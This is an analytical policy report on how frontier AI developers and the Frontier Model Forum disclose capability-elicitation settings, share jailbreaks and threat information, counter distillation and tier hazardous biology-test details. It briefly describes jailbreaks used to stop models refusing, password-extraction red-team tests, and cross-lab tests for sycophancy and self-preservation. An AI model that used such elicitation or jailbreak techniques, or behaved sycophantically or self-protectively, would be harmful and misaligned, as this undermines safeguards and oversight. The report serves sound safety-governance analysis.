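| Computation per task | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
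| Prompt development effort | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Further training | Named | Named | Not in summary | Absent |
| Stopping rule | Absent | Specified | Not in summary | Absent |
| Scoring | Named | Specified | Not in summary | Named |
| Margin for later techniques | Named | Named | Not in summary | Absent |

By this count, neither public document is more specific than the Forum's, and the only one that specifies anything comes from a non-profit. But the table doesn't show that the network asks for more detailed records than the Forum does. The network tells testers to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also asks them to note every change to the prompts, why they made it and how it affected the results. Publishing that record would give a second team most of what it needs to repeat the test,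 even though the network doesn't choose the values. The Forum describes reports in which companies explain how they chose their thresholds and what the results imply, but it doesn't ask them to state the number of attempts or the computing budget. For biology tests, it has proposed putting elicitation details in a restricted tier.

Public researchers are much more specific when they report their own experiments. McFadyen and colleagues give values for six of the nine items. They name each model and its release month, and list the tools for each benchmark (a command line and Python for some, none for others). Each model made five separate attempts at each task under each feedback condition, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended when the model reached the token limit or when another model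 judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. If the researchers were giving feedback, the attempt also ended at the first fully correct answer.

The paper is just as clear about scoring. Its main results count the best answer a model submitted during an attempt. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone relying on a model for medical advice would not usually know which answer to keep, so the best-answer score could overstate how much the model would help them.

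AISI keeps its cyber tasks private, so an outside team could not repeat the 2-hour and 14-hour estimates even if it knew every setting. The team could still judge how thorough the test was, and could run other cyber tasks at the same budgets to see whether the scores rose by a similar amount.

### Whether the science is too young

The Forum calls its report a snapshot of a rapidly advancing science, and public bodies agree that the field is immature. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide, writing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft. It is still trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs.

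Some of the gaps have a good explanation. None of the four guides specifies a margin for later techniques or how much work should go into prompts. Nobody can know how much better people will be at using a model six months after its release. The right computing budget also differs so much between benchmarks that one number for all of them would be misleading, so the Forum was wise not to offer one.

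The youth of the science is a weaker explanation for why the guidance doesn't specify attempts, computing budgets or stopping rules. METR handled all of these in 2024, when the science was even younger, by writing rules that adapt to the task and the uncertainty of the result. METR was also able to admit that it had no defensible set of thresholds and still publish the rest of its method.

The immaturity of evaluation science is an even weaker reason for not reporting settings that a team has already chosen. A team doesn't need a mature science to report the test date, whether a reasoning mode was on, or how many attempts it gave the model. Academic researchers often leave out such details too, so the Forum's members are not unusual if they omit them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited a large set of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and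 education. Among the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the test.

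## What members disclose in their own reports

Each Forum member writes its own model reports without needing rivals to agree on the wording, so these reports help explain why the joint guidance leaves out some details. A company that publishes the token limit for a biology test evidently doesn't consider the number too dangerous or too valuable to reveal, and the Forum could have included a similar one as an example. If companies also omit the number from their own reports, drafting by committee can't be the only reason the guidance lacks it.

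### The STREAM standard

To compare reports, a reader first needs a list of what a good one contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew one up for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Most of them work at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI or Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

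| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which tools the model could use |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
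| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, a test graded by people has no automated grader to describe. A report earns half a point for a criterion if it meets a stated minimum, and a full point if it adds further detail.

For elicitation methods, a developer must at minimum describe how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, what tools and scaffolding it had, and any extra training. For full credit, the developer must also give its limits on tokens or time, its sampling settings, the data it used for extra training and an account of how it designed the prompts. Other criteria cover the model version, the number of runs and the scoring. Together, the criteria cover seven of the nine items that a second team needs to repeat an elicitation result, omitting the stopping rule and the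 margin for later techniques. Like the Forum, McCaslin and colleagues don't choose the values, but they want developers to publish the ones they used, whereas the Forum has proposed restricting them for biology tests.

They also wrote a sample answer for each criterion, with invented figures. In one, a company worries about a small group of novices with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. In another, the company decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. In a third, the company limits each response to 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds, and six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. The company that tested Heron 2 could have disclosed most of its 13 choices in a page or two of sentences like these.

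A developer can omit hazardous or secret details from its report without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. It can also black out parts of an example question.

STREAM measures how fully a company describes its tests, so a company could run a poor test and still score well by describing it fully.

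### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to score reports on OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). They chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so their results probably overstate how much the industry as a whole discloses. The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have written them to fit it.

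For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. For Gemini, only one did the initial scoring. Before finalising the results, they sent them to each company's safety team and considered any objections. They left out uplift studies and red teaming, which this version of STREAM doesn't cover.

| Report | Benchmark | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
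|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset, its highest count | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a weapons-knowledge proxy, its joint highest counts | 5 of 19 each |

These counts combine full and partial credit, so 11 of 20 could mean anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points. Of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues counted, 16 received full or partial credit in at least one of the three reports, and eight received full credit in at least one. A company could have improved its report considerably by copying the best practice of its two rivals.

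Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results from the same virology test, but they disclosed different details. Google gave confidence intervals but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Hazard and secrecy don't easily explain these omissions, since each company left out something that a competitor published. Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

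The version of the test also affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI had its models choose one correct answer to each virology question, and o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

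No report met the remaining seven criteria, even partially. These included an example question with an answer, a sufficient account of elicitation, and the conditions that would have led the company to a different conclusion. A company must disclose every item in the minimum to earn half a point for elicitation, so one that disclosed some of them would still score zero. According to Reed and colleagues, many reports give some basic information, but too little for a reader to judge whether better elicitation would have raised the model's scores.

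The lack of example questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons without showing even a redacted one, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a project. OpenAI had published a redacted example in an earlier study, which suggests that companies can sometimes show readers what a dangerous test is like without revealing its content.

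The evidence on thresholds is more mixed. Anthropic was more specific than the Forum and published a threshold for each benchmark, though it didn't explain how it would combine several results into a decision. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally but didn't publish them in detail.

Committee drafting is hard to blame for the lack of elicitation detail in the Forum's April 2025 guidance, because three Forum members omitted similar detail from their own reports that spring. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have worried about helping attackers or giving away commercially valuable methods. They also allow that developers may not have thought about some of these items. Three reports from one season can't establish why the detail was missing, and the researchers accept that other readers might have scored some criteria differently. Their impression was that model reports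 were becoming more detailed over time.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic disclosed more about some of its tests a year later in its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. The card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first but not the second.

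For the second threshold, it ran two automated tests with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. In the other, it predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic describes the settings for these tests much more fully than those for its tests on known biological weapons:

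| | Known-weapon tests | RNA design | Virus-shell prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Some scores from an earlier version without safeguards | Final version | Final version |
| Attempts | Not stated | 8 | 8 in each of five conditions |
| Token limit | Not stated | 1 million | 2 million |
| Time limit for using tools | Not stated | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Tools | Not stated | A graphics processor and scientific Python libraries | A graphics processor and machine-learning libraries, no internet |
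| Outside partners | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and the Center for AI Safety | Dyno Therapeutics | Dyno Therapeutics |

On the RNA test, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. It also ran a version in which the model could study eight earlier attempts by an older model, with double the token limit and 24 hours to work. For the virus-shell test, Anthropic also gave a stopping rule, which was that the model should keep working until it was confident that more work wouldn't improve its answer. Another team could judge from these details how hard Anthropic had tried, but it couldn't repeat either test exactly, because the data are unpublished and Anthropic doesn't print the prompts.

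The Forum's 2026 papers contain no comparable numbers of attempts or computing budgets. One of its members published some examples that same year, so fear of spreading hazardous knowledge can't explain why the Forum gives none at all. Commercial secrecy can't explain it either, at least for tests like these. Both could still be reasons to withhold details of other tests, and one company's report is not evidence of what the other five members would be willing to publish.

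The known-weapon tests are harder to judge. Anthropic gives scores and the levels it considers notable. On the virology test, for instance, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of the tests. That would earn no credit under STREAM, which requires a report to contain the information itself. Anthropic also leaves some doubt about which version it tested. It writes in one place that it ran every test in the section on the final version, and in another that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards.

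The account may be less detailed because some details could be dangerous to publish, though disclosing a token limit would not help anyone make a weapon. It may also be less detailed because less depended on these results. Anthropic was already treating its models as having crossed the first threshold, and it says it may spend less time on a threshold when the corresponding safeguards are in place.

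A change to the virology test shows why settings still matter. Anthropic updated its software so that newer models could use different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 5's score then fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and readers can weigh that judgement because it published both sets of scores.

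Anthropic also reports how specialists rated the model's help on a published scale from 0 to 4. They generally worked with an earlier version that had web search and research tools but no safeguards. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means saving an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it 0. The scale is more precise than the word "significant" in the members' frameworks, but Anthropic doesn't say what pattern of ratings would put a model over the second threshold.

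In a separate exercise, Frontier Design Group paired each of five biologists with a specialist in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The pairing was a form of elicitation, because a biologist new to these models might get much less out of them.

The Forum recommends testing versions that refuse less often, but Anthropic suspects that its version without safeguards had worse scientific judgement than the final one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in its assessment. McCaslin and colleagues give an earlier example, in which an OpenAI model scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Removing refusals can therefore also make tests understate a model's capabilities, and testing both versions would help reveal this. In its account of its chemical and biological tests, Anthropic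 doesn't mention any extra training to improve the model's performance in biology.

Members sometimes acknowledge that they have withheld information. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out many of the company's internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Readers know that Anthropic removed these figures, but they can't check them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

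In the summer of 2025, Forum members OpenAI and Anthropic arranged directly with each other to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published their findings simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

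OpenAI published scores, examples of prompts and the models' replies, and passages of their written reasoning. It also labelled results obtained with reasoning switched off. Both Claude models and o3 achieved perfect scores on a test in which they had to keep a password secret while a user tried to trick them into revealing it. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Anthropic posted its findings on its *Alignment Science Blog*. It tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini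 were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

The exercise shows that two competitors can give each other special access and publish unflattering results. It is weaker evidence about whether they would share the details of a bioweapons test, because OpenAI was studying what models tend to do rather than the most they can do. Publishing a prompt that asks for a password is also much safer than publishing one about a pathogen.

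The companies shared model access and findings more than testing methods. Each used its own tests with few changes, which made fair comparisons difficult. For one test, OpenAI reused conversations that people had designed to exploit weaknesses in its own models. Claude did well, but it may have had different weaknesses that those conversations didn't test. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader.

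Access also depended on relations between the two companies. Engadget reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its models for allegedly breaching its terms of service. But according to Techzine, both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise.

OpenAI concluded that more standardisation and shared testing software would make such exchanges easier to repeat. Although the Forum has a mandate to support standards, OpenAI named the American and British government testing institutes as particularly valuable for this work.

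## How the private information-sharing agreement works

All six Forum members had signed a standing agreement for sharing safety information with each other by 28 March 2025, when the Forum announced it. OpenAI and Anthropic were already part of it when they tested each other's models that year. Only members can see the information shared under it, so in principle they could use it to exchange the testing details they leave out of their joint guidance and their own reports.

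The Forum first tried sharing information that was already public. It alerted researchers at member firms to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Over the year before the announcement, members' experts and lawyers worked out what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed.

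The Forum has not published the agreement's text but has described it in several public documents. In outline, a company that learns something relevant checks whether it fits one of three categories, decides whether to send it, and relies on recipients to use it only for permitted purposes.

### What a member may send

Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no requirement that signatories share any particular information. As far as an outsider can tell, a member could remain in good standing after discovering something alarming and telling nobody.

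One category is vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model that someone could exploit. Besides jailbreaks, the Forum mentions adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Another category, threats, covers attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it. For example, a member might share the internet addresses of a group that has been trying to steal its model. The last category, capabilities of concern, includes abilities related to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and *model autonomy*, a model's capacity to act without human direction.

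The information must also concern problems unique to frontier AI, so a flaw in ordinary payroll software would presumably not qualify, even if every member used it.

The Frontier Model Forum gives its fullest account of the agreement in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, where it calls the categories of information concrete and well defined. That is a fair description of vulnerabilities, since a recipient can try a jailbreak and see whether it works. Capabilities of concern are harder to recognise. The Forum defines them as capabilities with the potential to cause large-scale harm, but it doesn't say how capable a model has to be. If a model completes six of the ten steps in a simulated attack on a power company, one member might report it and another might wait until a model completes all ten. The Forum's guidance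 on capability thresholds has the same gap.

The definition also seems to leave out reassuring results. Suppose a company finds that a popular biology benchmark greatly exaggerates what models can do in a laboratory. Other testers would want to know, but this is a weakness in a test rather than a dangerous capability or a flaw in a model.

The boundary of the threats category is also unclear. A criminal who gets a model to help write ransomware just by asking hasn't broken into the model or obviously manipulated it. But the Forum's early briefings drew on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which cover this kind of misuse, so members may interpret the category broadly.

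The Forum says it kept the scope narrow on purpose. Caution about antitrust law is one likely reason, but the brief gives a practical one. A narrow scope lets the Forum bring together the teams at each company that work on a particular risk and give them information they need. If members sent everything that might be relevant, those teams would have to search through a lot of material without context. Meserole similarly recommended to Congress that channels for frontier AI risks favour information people can act on over volume.

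Even with a narrow scope, a team that receives ten jailbreaks in a week has to decide which to fix first. When the Frontier Model Forum released its jailbreak ratings in November 2026, it said that organisations without a common method might assess the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on minor ones. It has not published a comparable scale for capability findings.

### What recipients may do with it

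The Forum lists nine permitted uses in the May 2026 brief and ties each of them to safety or security:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build up intelligence, such as profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development, including by generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps |
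| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Inform benchmarks and red teaming that identify and reduce safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on safety and security |
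| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Of the subjects the agreement covers, model evaluations are the most relevant to the missing testing details. If one member reports that its model can find a certain kind of software flaw, the agreement allows the others to build a test for the same ability, but not to use the report to decide which features to sell next year.

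The agreement permits these actions but doesn't require them. According to the Forum's public account, a company that receives a jailbreak doesn't have to test its own model against it, fix the problem or tell the sender what happened.

Some of the permissions are hard to interpret without the agreement's full text. A recipient may use shared information for research that enables independent evaluations, but the Forum doesn't say whether the recipient may give that information to an independent evaluator such as METR. It also doesn't say whether an item goes to all the other members or only to those the sender chooses, who checks that the item qualifies, or how long recipients may keep it. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that allow candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, but it doesn't describe how they work.

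### Sharing, reporting and response

Much of the May 2026 brief distinguishes this kind of exchange from two others. Suppose a developer discovers that its model ignores its safeguards when a user puts a request inside a long detective story. The developer sends the story to other companies so they can check their own models. The Forum calls this *information sharing*.

In May, a criminal uses a similar story to get help with an attack on a water company. The law requires the developer to notify a regulator, which is called *incident reporting*. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers block the criminal's accounts, repair the safeguard and look for other victims, which is called *incident response*.

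Information-sharing is continuous, can go in any direction and is meant to help everyone learn. Incident reporting is usually compulsory and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response takes place while the incident is still unfolding, and the affected company leads it, sometimes with help from outside lawyers, technical specialists and government agencies.

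The Forum's main argument for the distinction is that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. It wants voluntary channels to handle near misses, such as the detective story in March, which no one had yet used to cause harm. It also warns that broad definitions of an incident would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines could force companies to report before they understand the cause.

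The Forum has a stake in this argument, because its members would have to file the reports. The point about near misses is still plausible, since a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing mistake if it expects a fine for doing so. But the argument only supports having a voluntary channel alongside compulsory reporting. It doesn't show that companies will volunteer the most important information.

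Regulators therefore don't automatically learn what members tell one another. In slides of the same title for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". But Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Forum also says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, as its founders intended in 2023, but so far the only private channel it has described as operating is the one among its members.

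### The first year

Almost a year into the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update*, published on 16 February 2026, that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers. The Forum mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and says that these supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop material on *dual-use prompts*, requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus infects cells, for example, might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. The material includes test datasets and documents on how models should respond to such prompts. The Forum said it hoped to share more later in the year, but by September 2026, no title on its list of publications mentioned dual-use prompts.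 It may have circulated the material privately, since it also said it wanted to develop tools too sensitive to release publicly.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms, but it didn't describe any of them. The public accounts of the first year also leave out how many items members sent, how many members sent anything, how quickly recipients acted, and whether anyone broke the limits on using the information. The Forum's December 2025 annual report covers the agreement too, but gives no figures.

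Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share a lot or almost nothing. Six companies could truthfully have published the same update whether they had exchanged five jailbreaks or had exchanged 400 and fixed most of them within a week. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but an attacker would learn little from a statement that, for example, members had exchanged 60 items, nine of them about capabilities, and that recipients had typically replied within eight days.

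The update is also ambiguous about testing. The Forum says that members shared "the covered information above", which includes capabilities of concern, but none of its three specific examples is a finding about a capability or a method for testing one. The closest example is the sets of test data, but the Forum developed them to reduce the risks from dual-use prompts, so they may measure whether a model gives a suitable answer rather than how capable it is.

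In the same update, the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. There is no public sign that this has begun. In May 2026, the Forum was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and it announced no new participants in a late June version of its information-sharing page. Its September list of publications includes nothing further about the expansion, and the Forum mentioned no such trial when it released the jailbreak ratings in November. It could be running one privately. The May brief also uses "pilot" for sharing among the six members, so the word doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders are taking part.

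### A finding, a recipe and a test set

To see what the rules might mean for capability testing, suppose the invented company behind Heron 2 has joined the Forum and trained Heron 3. It gives the model a private set of 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures, on which virologists average 60%. With ordinary prompts, Heron 3 scores 49%. The testers then spend two months on elicitation and raise its score to 71%.

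The company could now send three things to the other members. The first is the finding that Heron 3 can outperform virologists on this skill. The second is the elicitation recipe, which consists of a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing, software that makes it check its answers against photographs, a limit of eight million tokens per question, and extra training on 4,000 worked examples. The third is the test set.

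The finding fits the category of capabilities of concern because the skill bears on the development of biological weapons. Recipients could use it to decide what to test in their own models. But the company could satisfy the public description of the agreement with a single sentence, such as "Heron 3 can outperform virologists at diagnosing failed experiments". A rival that received only this sentence could be falsely reassured. It might test its own model with ordinary prompts, get 50% and conclude that the problem was peculiar to Heron 3, when the method behind the finding might have raised the score to 70%.

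The company might also tell a government. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes Google's policy for this in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If Google judges that a model has reached one of its capability thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would help safety. Google keeps some discretion, but the policy identifies when it should decide whether to share information. The Forum's public descriptions of its agreement don't identify an event that should prompt such a decision.

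The jailbreak is the only part of the recipe that clearly fits the agreement. It is a vulnerability, and the Forum says members may share information and "artifacts" related to jailbreaks, which suggests the company could send the exact prompt. The checking software, token limit and training examples are not flaws in a model. They could count as information about a capability, since Heron 3's score means little without them, but the Forum's examples for that category include only information about the capabilities themselves.

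The list of permitted uses governs only what recipients may do with information that already qualifies under the agreement, so it doesn't establish whether an elicitation recipe qualifies. Recipients may use shared information to improve their evaluations, and a recipe would be very useful for that. A company could reasonably argue for sending the whole recipe, but it could just as reasonably send only the jailbreak if it preferred to keep the rest private.

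It is also unclear whether the agreement allows a member to send another member a private set of test questions about dangerous skills. The questions are a tool for measuring a capability, which is different from information that a model has it. The Forum has used the agreement to develop sets of test data, so such material is not entirely outside its scope, but that doesn't show that members may share private tests of this kind.

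Sharing the questions could also ruin them as a test. Recipients are allowed to use shared information to generate training data that closes known safety gaps. Suppose a rival uses the 200 questions to write thousands of similar ones and trains its model to refuse them all. This might make its product safer, but if the rival later runs the original test, refusals may lower the score to 10% and hide what the model can do. To avoid this, the rival would have to test a version without that training, or keep the questions away from the people who train the model.

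The limit on how recipients use shared information is easiest to respect when the information is a jailbreak. A company that learns of a jailbreak has an obvious reason to fix it and little other commercial use for it. The sender may be able to check whether it was fixed by trying the jailbreak on the recipient's public model a month later.

An elicitation method has many more uses. Software that helps a model diagnose a failed experiment in a safety test could also help it do so for a pharmaceutical company. Suppose a rival's engineer reads Heron 3's recipe in June and the rival releases a much better laboratory assistant in October. The engineer may have copied the checking software, which would break the limit, or the rival's product team may have been working on the same idea since January. The sender can't tell which happened from the product. The engineer will also still remember the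 method when moving to a different project.

Companies could reduce this risk by giving shared methods only to a separate safety team, recording who opens them and letting an auditor inspect the records. The public accounts don't show whether members do any of this. Strictly separating the safety team would also conflict with the Forum's April 2025 advice that testers should work closely with the teams that do a model's final training. Those teams are among the people best placed to use a better elicitation method to improve a product.

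Members do have some informal protection, because they expect to deal with one another again. A company that suspected a rival of misusing its methods could stop sharing them. The Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear a competitive disadvantage. But when nobody can prove misuse, an honest company could lose access because it happened to have the same idea.

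### Adversarial distillation

The most specific public report of members using the Forum to exchange information concerns the copying of their models. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own flagship model. *Adversarial Distillation*, the Forum's issue brief of 23 February 2026, deals with people who covertly distill someone else's model, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

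A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to distillers. Developers usually hide most of it from users, so a distiller may ask the model to explain every step of a hard science problem and save the explanation as training material. The distiller can also ask the model to correct flawed reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. Another method is to train the student model until a separate program can no longer tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

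Ordinary customers do many of the same things. A teacher might ask for a worked solution to a physics problem, and a software company might use a model to grade thousands of answers. The Forum says this makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. As in its other guidance, it names the methods distillers use and the abilities they want to copy, but doesn't say what number or pattern of requests should arouse suspicion. The omission makes sense here, because a distiller who knew the limit could stay below it.

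Sharing information can make distillation easier to detect. Suppose three developers each investigate any group of linked accounts that makes more than 500,000 requests in a month. A distiller who wants 1.2 million answers could get 400,000 from each developer without triggering an investigation. If the developers compared the internet addresses behind suspicious accounts, they could see that one group had made all 1.2 million requests.

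Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), published on 6 April, cited people familiar with the matter who said that the three companies had started sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that violated their terms of service, particularly by Chinese competitors. The Forum doesn't mention such sharing in its February brief. The sharing would plausibly fit the agreement's threats category, which covers attackers and their methods of gaining unauthorised access, and recipients may use shared information to detect misuse.

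The Forum argues that a student model can acquire its teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. For example, a student trained on a model's best programming work might become good at attacking computers while learning little about when to refuse. Meserole also told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, which state-linked attackers could then exploit. If someone openly released a distilled model, he added, criminals could use it without worrying about safeguards.

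How much danger a distilled model poses depends on what its developer copied, how much computation went into training it and what safeguards the developer added. A start-up that copied a model's knowledge of tax law and trained its own model to refuse dangerous requests would break the original developer's terms of use and might take some of its customers, but would create little risk of catastrophe. The three companies were reportedly looking for violations of their terms of service, so their search would cover both the tax start-up and someone building a tool for cyberattacks.

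In most cases, though, safety and commercial protection call for the same action. Blocking a distiller's accounts may keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, and it also protects an expensive product from a cheaper copy. A rule that recipients may use information only for safety and security does little to separate these motives. A company that tells its rivals about suspicious accounts gives up little and may get useful warnings in return. The incentives are very different for Heron 3's elicitation recipe, because a company that shares its best elicitation methods may help its rivals build a better product.

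The reported exchange therefore shows that fierce competitors will use the Forum when they face a common commercial threat, but it is much weaker evidence that they would use the Forum to share testing methods. The exchange may not be enough to stop distillation either. IAPS's policy paper *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should step in. It notes that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips could limit it.

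The companies may also have been unsure how much they could legally tell one another. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole asked Congress for clearer legal guidance, including on export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

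## Hazardous information as a reason for withholding detail

Someone trying to make a biological weapon might find Heron 3's elicitation recipe as useful as its fictional developer did, so the company would have a good reason to keep the recipe secret even if it had no competitors.

The fullest case for withholding such details is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief on what companies should disclose about biological safety tests. It recommends releasing information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so won't create a hazard, so a company that is unsure whether a detail is dangerous should withhold it.

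The Forum is similarly cautious with its own papers. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it publishes material on biological threats only after careful review by specialists. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes a similar rule for papers on cyberattacks.

### The three tiers

The March 2025 brief sorts information into tiers by who may see it. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change depending on the test result.

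| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, elicitation\* |
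| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

The public tier is fairly demanding. A company should publish one example question from each benchmark, after removing any dangerous detail such as the name of a virus. It should also explain its calculations well enough for readers to assess them, report the scores of any human participants, and mention any doubt about whether the study was large enough to detect an effect.

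The tier for trusted networks includes full threat models, which would set out who might carry out an attack and how. If the attack could be extremely destructive, the Forum wants companies to withhold most of the threat model even from trusted experts.

The private tier covers information such as the exact method for exploiting a flaw in a particular model. A company may share this more widely once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. According to a footnote, evaluators may also consider sharing private test sets through a trusted network such as the Forum. The Forum therefore saw itself as a possible route for sharing material like Heron 3's 200 questions, but the footnote doesn't show whether the sharing agreement it announced ten days later covers them.

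Companies may disclose less if a test reveals a danger. If Heron 3 crosses a capability threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. If the test instead reveals a serious flaw that attackers could exploit, the developer may have to withhold the model's name. The Forum's advice conflicts when such a model is already on sale. It recommends naming the model so that outside security experts can help fix the flaw, but it also tells companies not to publish the name if the flaw could significantly increase biological risks.

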